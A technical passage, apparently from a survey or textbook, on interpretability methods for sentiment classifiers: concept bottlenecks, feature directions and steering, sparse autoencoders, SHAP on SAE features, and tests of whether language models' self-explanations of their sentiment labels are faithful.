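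Madsen and colleagues measure this by the concepts' share of the total size of the contributions, which was 0.876. This share includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the prediction a person can read. It also adds absolute values, which can hide cancellation. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unnamed ones −5 and the remainder +1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the entire net score of 1 comes from the remainder.

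Interventions provide evidence that the concept vectors affect the output. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, Madsen and colleagues added the concept's vector to the model's internal activations while it generated text. A language model rated the presence of the concept from 0 to 2. The average rating for presence rose from 0.03 to 1.07, while the rating for fluency fell from 1.11 to 0.97.

Whether the concepts' names are accurate has to be tested separately. For each of 34 concepts, people saw the words most strongly associated with it and rated several possible names from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. In an earlier stage with 100 concepts, participants found a recognisable idea in only 55% of their responses. Both stages tested the concept library, not whether Steerling-8B's own activations match the names. For the trained model,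 a language model compared each name with the output tokens that the concept promotes most and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5.

Madsen and colleagues similarly distinguish causal faithfulness, which concerns a concept's effect on the output, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns whether the concept's description is accurate. For example, a concept called "sports" may also encode gender, in which case its numerical contribution would be correct but its name would be incomplete. They also say that their guarantees cover specific questions about attribution, not every computation in the model.

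Most of the computation takes place before the split into concepts. Suppose a concept called "disappointment" lowers the log-odds that a film review is positive by exactly 1.2. The concept may be active because the reviewer wrote "disappointed", or because the review mentions Iran and the model has learned to associate Iran with the concept. A developer can test this by replacing "Iran" with "Portugal" and checking whether the concept's activation changes.

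## Features inside the model

Training gave Steerling-8B a list of named concepts. Most classifiers have no such list, but their internal vectors may still contain features that correspond to praise or boredom. An explanation can then cite a feature instead of a word. For example, the model might have labelled a review negative because its boredom feature was strongly active. "Boring", "I checked my watch" and "two hours too long" could all activate that feature, whereas a word-level explanation would split the same reason across a dozen scores.

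### A feature as a direction

Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of a model's activations. Each layer produces a vector of activations, h, at every position in the text. If d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the feature's strength at that position is the dot product h · d. For h = (1, 2) and d = (0.8, 0.6), the strength is 2.

There are three common ways to change a feature:

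- **Ablation** removes it. Subtracting 2 × d from h leaves (−0.6, 0.8), which has a strength of 0.
- **Steering** adds a multiple of d. Adding 1 × d gives (1.8, 2.6), with a strength of 3.
- **Patching** copies the strength from another text. If the feature has a strength of −1.5 in a negative review, patching that value in gives (−1.8, −0.1).

The remaining layers then run on the altered vector, and the change in the output is the effect of the intervention.

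### Reading a feature and changing it

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict a label from a model's internal vectors. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues use probes to find the layers of LLaMA models that represent sentiment most clearly. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

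Suppose features A and B always have the same strength in natural texts, and the model's output depends only on B. A probe given only A predicts the output perfectly, but ablating A doesn't change the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use a similar example and prove more broadly that records of which features were active alongside which outputs cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention that moves the vector in a direction along which natural texts never vary. Someone with access to the model's weights can find that effect by computing gradients or running the intervention.

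### One direction for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a single direction with positive sentiment at one end and negative at the other. They used short artificial reviews with the pattern "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb]ed it", and collected the vectors at the adjectives. They then found a direction in five ways:

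1. Subtract the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones.
2. Split the vectors into two clusters without using the labels, and connect the centres.
3. Take the direction along which the vectors vary most.
4. Train a logistic regression probe and use its weights.
5. Search for the direction whose patching changes the model's output most. This method is called distributed alignment search (DAS).

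In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. The direction's strength at a word also depended on context. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the strength at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

To test whether the model used the direction, Tigges and colleagues patched it between positive and negative texts in Pythia-1.4b, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The table shows how often this reversed the model's prediction:

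| Method | Artificial reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Two clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Direction of most variation | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

All five directions affected the output, but on real film reviews the DAS direction, which was chosen for its effect on the output, reversed three times as many predictions as the probe's direction. DAS has an advantage because its training objective resembles the test, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit. However, it was trained on artificial reviews and still performed best on real ones.

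### What removing the direction does

For the removal test, Tigges and colleagues used a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, and treebank sentences that contained a comma and the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the DAS direction at every position and layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

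They then ablated the direction only at commas. Accuracy fell by 18 points, which is 36% of the above-chance accuracy and nearly half of the drop from ablating at all positions. Commas account for less of the effect on a finer measure, the gap between the model's raw scores for "positive" and "negative", which shrank by 18% compared with 71% for all positions. Both results show that the model had stored some sentiment information at commas, even though commas don't express sentiment themselves.

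Replacing the whole vector at each comma with an average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, about as much as removing the sentiment direction alone. Most of the information the model used from the commas for this task seems to lie along that direction.

The effect of punctuation also depends on the distance between the opinion and the prediction. In short stories about two people who love or hate parties, Tigges and colleagues patched either the full stop after an opinion or the words before it. Patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words when no text separated the opinion from the prediction, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did. IMDb film reviews are much longer, so punctuation may matter even more there, but the experiment did not include them.

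### What this means for word scores

Inside the model, the vector at a word's position can also hold information from other words. In "wonderful acting, dull plot", the vector at the comma may hold the praise that came before it. A method that traces influence back to the input, such as integrated gradients, can still credit "wonderful", while one that scores internal positions, such as attention weights, may highlight the comma. The two explanations describe different stages of the same computation, and readers will misunderstand the second if they think it scores the comma itself rather than the vector at that position.

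This supports the earlier warning that head-based token attribution might highlight a full stop because GPT-2 has gathered a sentence's meaning there. It also complicates deletion tests. Masking a comma removes a place where the model stores sentiment, so the output could change even though the comma carries no opinion. The model might also store the sentiment at a neighbouring token instead. Tigges and colleagues changed the vectors at commas rather than deleting them, so their results do not show which would happen.

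Hiding punctuation to make a display cleaner can therefore remove a real part of the explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders

Tigges and colleagues knew which feature they wanted. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without being told what they are. It has two parts:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the vector h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of which are zero. The function σ may, for example, keep only the ten largest strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping few features active.

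With the numbers used above, an SAE might rewrite h = (1, 2) as 2 × "praise" + 1 × "boredom", where "praise" is (0.8, 0.6) and "boredom" is (−0.6, 0.8). If the rest of the model output the first coordinate as the log-odds, ablating "boredom" would raise the log-odds from 1.0 to 1.6. A real model's later layers are nonlinear, so a tester has to run them to find the effect of an ablation.

SAE features get their names after training, unlike the concepts in a concept bottleneck. A person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and describes what they share. This procedure observes the feature's activations without testing their effect on the model's output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which studies SAEs trained on a toy model whose true features are known, notes that an SAE direction can match a true feature exactly while the encoder fails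 to activate it when the feature is present. As a check, the paper proposes ablating the SAE feature and comparing the change in the matching output with the average change in all the others.

### Scoring SAE features on SST-2

A text can activate many SAE features at once, so a developer needs to know which of them mattered. One approach is to apply SHAP or integrated gradients to features instead of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on SST-2 with GPT-2 Small and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7:

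1. They ran each text through GPT-2 and recorded the SAE features at the last token.
2. They trained two probes to predict sentiment from these features: a logistic regression (76.1% accuracy) and a small neural network (73.5%).
3. They kept the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the logistic regression and were active in at least 5% of texts.
4. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, and averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 texts.
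5. They steered each feature at the last token and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

For the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well about which features were important, with rank correlations from 0.42 (SHAP and gradient × input) to 0.80 (integrated gradients and gradient × input). Their agreement with the measured effects was much weaker. In the table below, "importance" compares the sizes of the scores and effects, and "direction" also takes their signs into account:

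| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Logistic regression | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | – |

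Four results remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests: the importance results of 0.256, 0.278 and 0.279, and the direction result for probe weights. Xie and Al-Moubayed count more than four because they list the first row as three methods, but for a linear probe those methods give identical scores by definition.

They also drew random sets of 20 features, and no result from these smaller sets remained significant after correction. This is weak evidence against the methods, since 20 features are too few to detect a correlation of 0.26. The importance correlation for the logistic regression averaged 0.264 over ten draws, almost the same as with all 116 features.

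### Why the averaged scores have unreliable signs

The near-zero results for direction look like a serious failure, but averaging may have caused much of it. For the logistic regression, a feature's averaged SHAP score is

weight × (average strength in the scored texts − average strength in 100 background texts)

The scored texts and the background texts come from the same random split of SST-2, so a feature's average strength differs between them mainly by chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and an average strength of 0.30 in the scored texts. Its score is −0.04 if it averages 0.32 in the background texts, but +0.04 if it averages 0.28 in a different background sample. The feature supports "positive" in both cases, but the sign of its score depends on the background sample.

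The probe's weights do not have this problem, and they reached 0.41 for direction.

Chance differences could also affect the importance results. These differences tend to be larger for features with larger activations, and Xie and Al-Moubayed steered those features more strongly to match their natural scale. Part of the correlation of about 0.26 may therefore reflect activation size. The researchers repeated the test with equal steering, but on only 20 features.

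SHAP scores for single texts avoid the averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features on 100 texts and compared the effects with each text's own scores. Among active features, the correlation for direction was 0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed correctly conclude that single-text scores are better for direction, but those scores were still only weakly related to the effects, and most of the gap comes from the negative correlations for the averaged scores.

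### The explanation of a probe tested on a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed test attributions that explain the probe by measuring how GPT-2 responds to interventions. They chose this test because people who explain SAE features usually want to learn about the language model. But an attribution that is perfectly faithful to the probe can fail the test because the probe and GPT-2 use different features.

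Adding an amount α to a feature changes the logistic regression probe's log-odds by exactly weight × α, so apart from differences in α, the weights perfectly explain how the probe responds to steering. Yet their correlation with the effects on GPT-2 was only 0.10 for importance. The mismatch between probe and model could therefore account for all of the weakness in the importance results, but not for the near-zero direction results, because the weights did much better on direction.

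Guo and colleagues studied the same mismatch in four language models, including GPT-2, on tasks such as naming capitals and doing arithmetic. They compared how well a linear probe and the gradient of the model's own output predicted the effect of ablating a single SAE feature. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%.

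The probe's result is below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe read only the final position, and many features were active only earlier in the text. For GPT-2, it predicted almost no effect for 37% of the feature-task pairs even though the gradient predicted one. Xie and Al-Moubayed's main test avoids this source of error because it steered only the last token, where their probes also read the features. The 17% to 35% range therefore doesn't estimate how often their probes were wrong.

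GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" is also a noisy measure of sentiment, because the text contains no instruction to judge the review. The preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases when Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted a sentiment word, and in 70% when they added one. This noise would lower the correlations even for a perfect method.

Measuring how the same steering changes the probe's output, and computing attributions directly for GPT-2's preference, would separate these causes. Without these measurements, the study is good evidence against using a probe's explanation to describe a language model, but it does not show that SHAP explains the probe badly. Its finding about agreement holds either way, because three methods that explain the same probe share the probe's errors.

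### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited texts to remove or add sentiment, either by deleting the only sentiment word or by adding a short clause such as "it was great." to a text that had none. A good method should give high scores to the features whose activation changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison feature, where 0.5 is chance.

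| Edit | SHAP, single text | SHAP, averaged | Probe weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Sentiment deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

Their explanation is that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence.

The design may exaggerate the difference. An inserted clause comes at the end of the text, next to the token where the features are read, while a deleted word can be anywhere. The clause also ends in a full stop, so some features may have changed because of the new sentence ending rather than the sentiment. When a word is deleted, its features are likely to be inactive in the edited text, so an explanation of that text can attribute little to them. Scoring the original text, which still contains the word, would allow a fairer comparison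 with insertion.

The averaged scores are the same for every text, yet they did exactly as well on insertions as scores computed for each text. An AUROC of 0.792 therefore does not show that SHAP found what was specific to a particular review. The inserted clauses may have changed features that generally rank high.

### Concepts for a fine-tuned classifier

General-purpose SAEs include thousands of features unrelated to sentiment. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, 2025) trained a smaller one, ClassifSAE, on the vectors from which a fine-tuned classifier makes its decision. They trained a linear classifier alongside it to reproduce the original model's labels from a small group of SAE features, which pushes the relevant information into that group. A penalty discourages features from being active in more than about 10% of texts.

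They searched for 20 concepts per classifier and evaluated them with three measures:

- **Recovery accuracy:** how often the classifier keeps its label when the concepts' reconstruction replaces the original vector.
- **Conditional flip rate:** how often ablating a concept changes the label, counting only texts in which the concept is active.
- **ConceptSim:** how similar the texts that activate a concept are to each other, according to a separate sentence encoder.

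The first two measures test the model, while ConceptSim is a stand-in for readability. The main competitor, HI-Concept, is not an SAE. Its training directly rewards concepts that change the output when removed. These are the conditional flip rates in percent on the two sentiment datasets, for three of the seven models:

| Method | IMDb, BERT | IMDb, GPT-J | IMDb, Llama 3.1 | Tweets, BERT | Tweets, GPT-J | Tweets, Llama 3.1 |
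| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HI-Concept | 39 | 59 | <1 | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| Ordinary SAE | <1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 29 |
| ClassifSAE | 5 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

No method is consistently the most influential. The ordinary SAE's 29% for Llama on tweets is less impressive than it looks because its recovery accuracy was only about 70%. This means the reconstruction changed almost a third of the labels before anyone removed a concept. Recovery accuracy was at least 93% for every other result in the table.

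On average across four datasets, two of which cover tasks other than sentiment classification, HI-Concept had the highest flip rate and ClassifSAE had the highest ConceptSim for every model except Llama 3.1. Le Bail and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between influence and interpretability. Some trade-off is expected because the most influential concept possible is the label itself. Removing a concept that only meant "negative" would flip many labels, but a developer would learn nothing new from it. For GPT-J on IMDb, HI-Concept's concepts were active in 74% of reviews on average, which seems too often for them to represent specific reasons such as a weak ending.

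ConceptSim hardly distinguished the methods on IMDb, where all the scores were between 0.29 and 0.31. It may also favor concepts that group reviews by subject. Reviews of horror films resemble each other, so a concept that groups them could score higher than a useful "boredom" concept, which would apply to horror films and comedies alike.

Le Bail and colleagues also connect concepts to words. In one sports story that a classifier had labelled as world news, they used integrated gradients to trace a "world" concept to the news agency tag "(AFP) AFP". Developers want to find spurious cues like this, but the example comes from news data, and the explanation again depends on a word-scoring method. Deleting the tag and rerunning the classifier would test the explanation directly.

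### More readable or more faithful?

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found only weak correlations (0 to 0.3) between measures of readability and faithfulness. It tested SAE features and single neurons, mainly in Pythia-70M and on general text. Readability meant that the words associated with a feature were similar in meaning, and faithfulness meant that perturbing the feature changed the model's output. SAE features did better than neurons on both, but worse than a concept learned from labelled examples.

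The evidence supports the view that SAE features are more readable than neurons and, in that small model, more influential. None of these studies compared SAE features with word scores on the same classifier using the same test, so they do not show that SAE features explain sentiment labels more faithfully.

One clear advantage of SAE features is that they allow a direct test of a claim about mechanism. Ablating a feature shows whether the rest of the model depends on it, which deleting a word cannot show. The test covers only what the SAE captures, since the reconstruction omits part of the original vector. As with Steerling-8B's concepts, a large effect does not show that the feature's name is right.

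A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on "Nancy" could find the features that the name activates and ablate them to see whether the label changes, then separately test the effect of swapping the name in the text. If both interventions change the label, those features probably carry the name's influence. If only the swap does, the name affects the label through something other than those features, and an explanation that lists them would be readable but incomplete.

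## Words that language models name as their reasons

A developer can ask a general language model whether a review is positive, instead of training a classifier, and then ask which words decided the answer. Researchers call the reply to the second question a self-explanation. Getting one takes almost no extra effort and requires no access to the model's internals.

When a language model is asked which words led to its sentiment label, it generates the explanation like any other text, by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token and choosing one. This procedure doesn't require the explanation to describe the computation that produced the label. If a review calls a film "awful", a model trained to give helpful answers will probably name that word, as most readers would, whether or not the word determined the label. The same weights produce both the label and the explanation, so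 the model could in principle draw on its own classification or simulate it, but whether it does has to be tested.

Nearly all the sentiment studies below used models from 2023 or 2024. Current models are much stronger, so the reported success rates are out of date, though the tests still apply.

### The redaction check

The main test comes from Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, the same three researchers who proposed masked fine-tuning. For a list of words, it works as follows:

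1. The model classifies the review. The prompt warns that some words may be redacted and allows four answers: positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
2. In a second session, the model lists the most important words, such that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
3. A program replaces those words with a marker that reads "REDACTED".
4. A fresh session classifies the redacted review, using the same prompt as in step 1.

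The list passes if the model can no longer determine the sentiment. The last step needs a fresh session because the earlier conversation could influence the new label.

An IMDb reviewer called a film about Ned Kelly "awful" and the worst in a long time, and complained that it looked as if it were set in America and that Ned had an Irish accent. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters labelled the review negative and named "awful" and "worst" as its reasons. It still labelled the review negative with both words redacted, so the list failed the faithfulness test.

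The unchanged label shows that the model could produce the same label without those two words, but they may still have contributed to the original decision. The complaints about the setting and the accent were still there, and the model may have relied on them only once the stronger words were gone.

An answer of "unknown" would have shown that the model needed at least some of the listed words, unless the gaps left by redaction caused that answer. Redacting the same number of random words would test whether the gaps were the cause. An "unknown" answer would not show where the list came from, since someone who had never used Llama 2 could have picked the same words. If the list contained every word in the review, the answer would also almost certainly be "unknown".

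When the question was asked differently about the same review, Llama 2 explained the same label with an entirely different set of words. Asked to redact the important words itself, it hid "Kelly", "America" and "Irish" and left "awful" and "worst" in place.

When asked for the smallest edit that would make the review positive (a counterfactual explanation), the model rewrote almost everything and called the film a "must-see". It labelled the new text positive in a fresh session, so the explanation passed, but a developer can learn very little from it about which words mattered.

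In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma and Llama 3 on 200 film-review extracts and on food recalls. The words the models named as their reasons could correlate with human annotations but did not fully reflect the models' decisions. Randl and colleagues consider counterfactuals more promising because anyone can check one by running the model again. They require a counterfactual to change the label and stay close to the original text.

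### ChatGPT on SST

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from SST and give every word a score from −1 to 1. They had no access to probabilities, so they also asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 and used that number in the deletion tests. These are the results when ChatGPT gave the label first and the scores second:

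| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Label flips without the top word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

No method was clearly best, here or when ChatGPT gave the scores first. Huang and colleagues conclude that self-explanations perform about as well as LIME and are much faster, since LIME took about 20 minutes per sentence. But the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered, so their similar results may only mean that the test could not show which was better.

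ChatGPT's stated confidence was a poor measure of the effect of removing words. It gave "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies" a confidence of 0.90, and still gave 0.80 when only "One of the" and "movies" were left. When ChatGPT scored the words before making its prediction, deleting a single word did not change the confidence for 82.6% of words.

The word scores were also coarse. Sentences averaged 18.2 words but only 2.7 different scores when ChatGPT gave the scores before the label, and 5.7 when it gave the label first. When Huang and colleagues put example scores in the prompt, ChatGPT reused them. In one case, it gave "great" 0.825 and "the" 0.033 in a new sentence, exactly as in the examples. This suggests that ChatGPT was imitating the prompt rather than measuring each word's effect.

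Asking ChatGPT for an explanation also lowered its accuracy, from 92% when it gave only a label to 88% when it added scores after the label and 85% when it gave the scores first. An explanation from one prompt may therefore be wrong about labels from another.

### Results vary by model, task and type of explanation

The redaction check uses only the model's label, not its stated confidence. Madsen and colleagues ran it on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral and found no type of explanation that was reliable across models. On IMDb, counterfactuals passed the check most often for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral, and redacted texts for the larger Falcon model.

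Faithfulness also depended on the task. The larger Llama 2 gave faithful word lists on a sentence-inference dataset and an artificial question-answering task, but not on IMDb. Its counterfactuals were faithful only on IMDb, possibly because a film review usually contains more redundant evidence than a simple question.

Madsen and colleagues warn that a failure is less informative than a pass, because another prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. However, rewording the prompts made little difference for the larger Llama 2 model. They also argue that unfaithful answers to even one natural prompt are a serious problem, since ordinary users will not try several.

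### Agreement with human annotators

*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares the words that four language models named as their reasons with the words that people marked and with LRP scores. The study used two sets of about 250 SST sentences, one of them also in Danish and Italian. Without a limit, the models returned 80% of the words in a sentence, while people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore set a maximum number of words based on the human annotations.

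They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical choices and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each mark six words in a 20-word sentence and share four of them, kappa is 0.52. On the English sentences, kappa between people and models was 0.53 to 0.60 for Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral. LRP had at most slight agreement with people or with the models' own lists.

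This is evidence of plausibility. To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the chosen words and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. Human rationales, self-explanations and LRP did about equally well. Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification.

The human rationales undermine that conclusion. The annotators chose their words without knowing how the models worked, yet their choices did as well as the models' own. A model could therefore get the same result by naming the words a person would name.

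LRP was also at a disadvantage because the tokens it ranked as most relevant were often in the instructions rather than the review. Those tokens may have influenced the output, but they don't help choose words in the review.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) checked DeepSeek-R1's explanations of 25,000 IMDb reviews against a linear classifier. When DeepSeek-R1's label was correct, its explanation mentioned more of the words that supported the linear classifier's label and fewer of the words that counted against it.

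This pattern could arise even if the explanations were unfaithful. Suppose the linear classifier correctly labels a review positive and DeepSeek-R1 labels it negative. The words that count against the positive label also support the negative one, so any explanation that justifies DeepSeek-R1's label will mention them. Patil says the method does not measure faithfulness to the model's internal reasoning.

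### Training a model to name the decisive word

If models do not name the right words by default, training might teach them to. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried this with Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their sentiment data were short tweets from a dataset called Sentiment140:

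1. For each tweet, they used leave-one-out, redacting words instead of deleting them, to find the word that most supported the model's own label.
2. They used that word as the model answer to "which word was most important?"
3. They also built a redacted tweet without that word, and a counterfactual in which another word replaced it.
4. They trained a separate model on each type, using 50,000 explanations and 10,000 of Tulu-2's original training examples so that it would keep its other abilities.

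The table shows the percentage of explanations that changed the label when applied to new tweets, before and after training. The last two columns allow any number of words, although training used only one:

| Type of explanation | One word, 7B | One word, 13B | Any number, 7B | Any number, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of words | 12.0 → 30.0 | 14.0 → 25.5 | 21.6 → 45.1 | 23.4 → 43.5 |
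| Redacted text | 10.2 → 27.1 | 11.0 → 20.4 | 7.4 → 15.4 | 12.5 → 17.4 |
| Counterfactual | 17.3 → 24.1 | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.6 → 23.1 | 34.5 → 49.7 |

A success rate of 30% may be close to the maximum. In a sample of 1,000 training tweets, redacting the most influential word changed the smaller model's label only 34.2% of the time. With only two labels, if redacting that word does not change the label, redacting any other single word will not either, so most tweets probably had no single decisive word to name.

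Training on correct sentiment labels instead of explanations left the success rate for word lists almost unchanged, at 12.6% and 14.1%. The gains therefore came from the explanations and not from extra training on tweets.

The gains with any number of words are harder to interpret because a longer list is more likely to change the label. When Doi and colleagues compared explanations of equal length, only the word lists were consistently better after training.

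A 13B model trained only on word lists for tweets also produced better redacted tweets and counterfactuals. Its word lists improved on other tasks too, by 7.2 percentage points on sentence inference and 4.4 on news topics. Training on redacted texts or counterfactuals did not carry over reliably to new tasks.

These results do not show that the model learned to inspect its own computation. The words in its successful explanations of tweets included "not", "no", "hate" and "miss", so it may have learned which words usually decide a tweet's sentiment. Doi and colleagues point out that the model named different words for news, such as "Iraq" and "Google". That rules out a fixed list, but a person without access to the model's computation would also choose different words for news. A stronger test would be to train a second model on the first one's explanations and see whether it could identify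 the first model's decisive words equally well.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, also penalise explanations for naming a word that made no difference, unlike the redaction check. They insert a word into a question and reward the explanation for mentioning it only if it changed the answer. For randomly inserted words, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3.

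Transfer to another kind of insertion, hints such as a teacher's opinion, was weak for Llama (0.18) and absent for Qwen. None of the data concerned sentiment. The rewards relied on the models' answers from before training, so Cheah and colleagues warn that part of the gain may come from changed answers rather than better explanations.

### Does the check measure faithfulness or self-consistency?

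Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that checks of this kind only compare a model's outputs with each other. A model could use one set of weights to label reviews and another to explain the labels. If their outputs happened to agree, the explanations would pass the check without describing how the model reached its labels. They regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

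They are right about claims of mechanism. But a list of words that the model supposedly needed is a claim that its classification would change without them, and redacting the words tests that claim directly. The result is informative whether the list came from introspection or a good guess.

An explanation also does not need to be self-consistent in this way to be faithful. Llama 2 could have used "awful" and "worst" to label the Ned Kelly review even though redacting them left the label unchanged.

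Parcalabescu and Frank also ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, none of which was sentiment classification. For one Llama 2 model on a sentence-inference dataset, the share of explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test, so a faithfulness percentage means little unless the test is named. Part of this spread is expected, because some tests apply to reasoning written before the answer and others to explanations written after it.

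Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to compare each input token's contribution to the answer with its average contribution to the words of the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions, from −1 to 1. If "not" and "bad" contribute +1.25 and −0.25 to the answer but +0.5 each to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.55.

CC-SHAP is more detailed than checking whether a label changed, but it doesn't account for the explanation's meaning. The explanation "the name Nancy had no influence" would probably depend heavily on the input word "Nancy". If the label did too, the explanation would be false, but its CC-SHAP score could still be high. Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, not faithfulness.

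### Testing a model through an interface

Many language models are available only through an interface that returns text. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, note that the size of these models and restricted access to them make gradient-based methods nearly impossible, so researchers test inputs and outputs instead. What a tester can do depends on what the interface returns:

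| Access | Tests it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Labels only | redaction, name swaps, inserted words, counterfactual edits |
| Token probabilities as well | leave-one-out, Shapley values, comprehensiveness and sufficiency |
| Weights and activations as well | gradients, LRP, interventions on internal features |

A tester who sees only labels can still estimate a probability by running the same prompt many times with random sampling and counting the answers. A hundred runs give a standard error of at most five percentage points. Leave-one-out on a 20-word sentence would take 2,100 runs, which is practical for a few disputed reviews but not for a whole test set. Asking the model to state its confidence takes fewer runs, but the ChatGPT results give reason not to rely on it.

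Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Madsen and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 partly because such changes would have made the results impossible to reproduce. A developer who relies on such a model has to repeat the tests after each update.

Swapping names can expose an incomplete self-explanation, even when a tester can compare only the labels. If a model gives only "wonderful" as its reason, but the label repeatedly changes when the tester replaces "Nancy" with other names, the explanation left out a cause.
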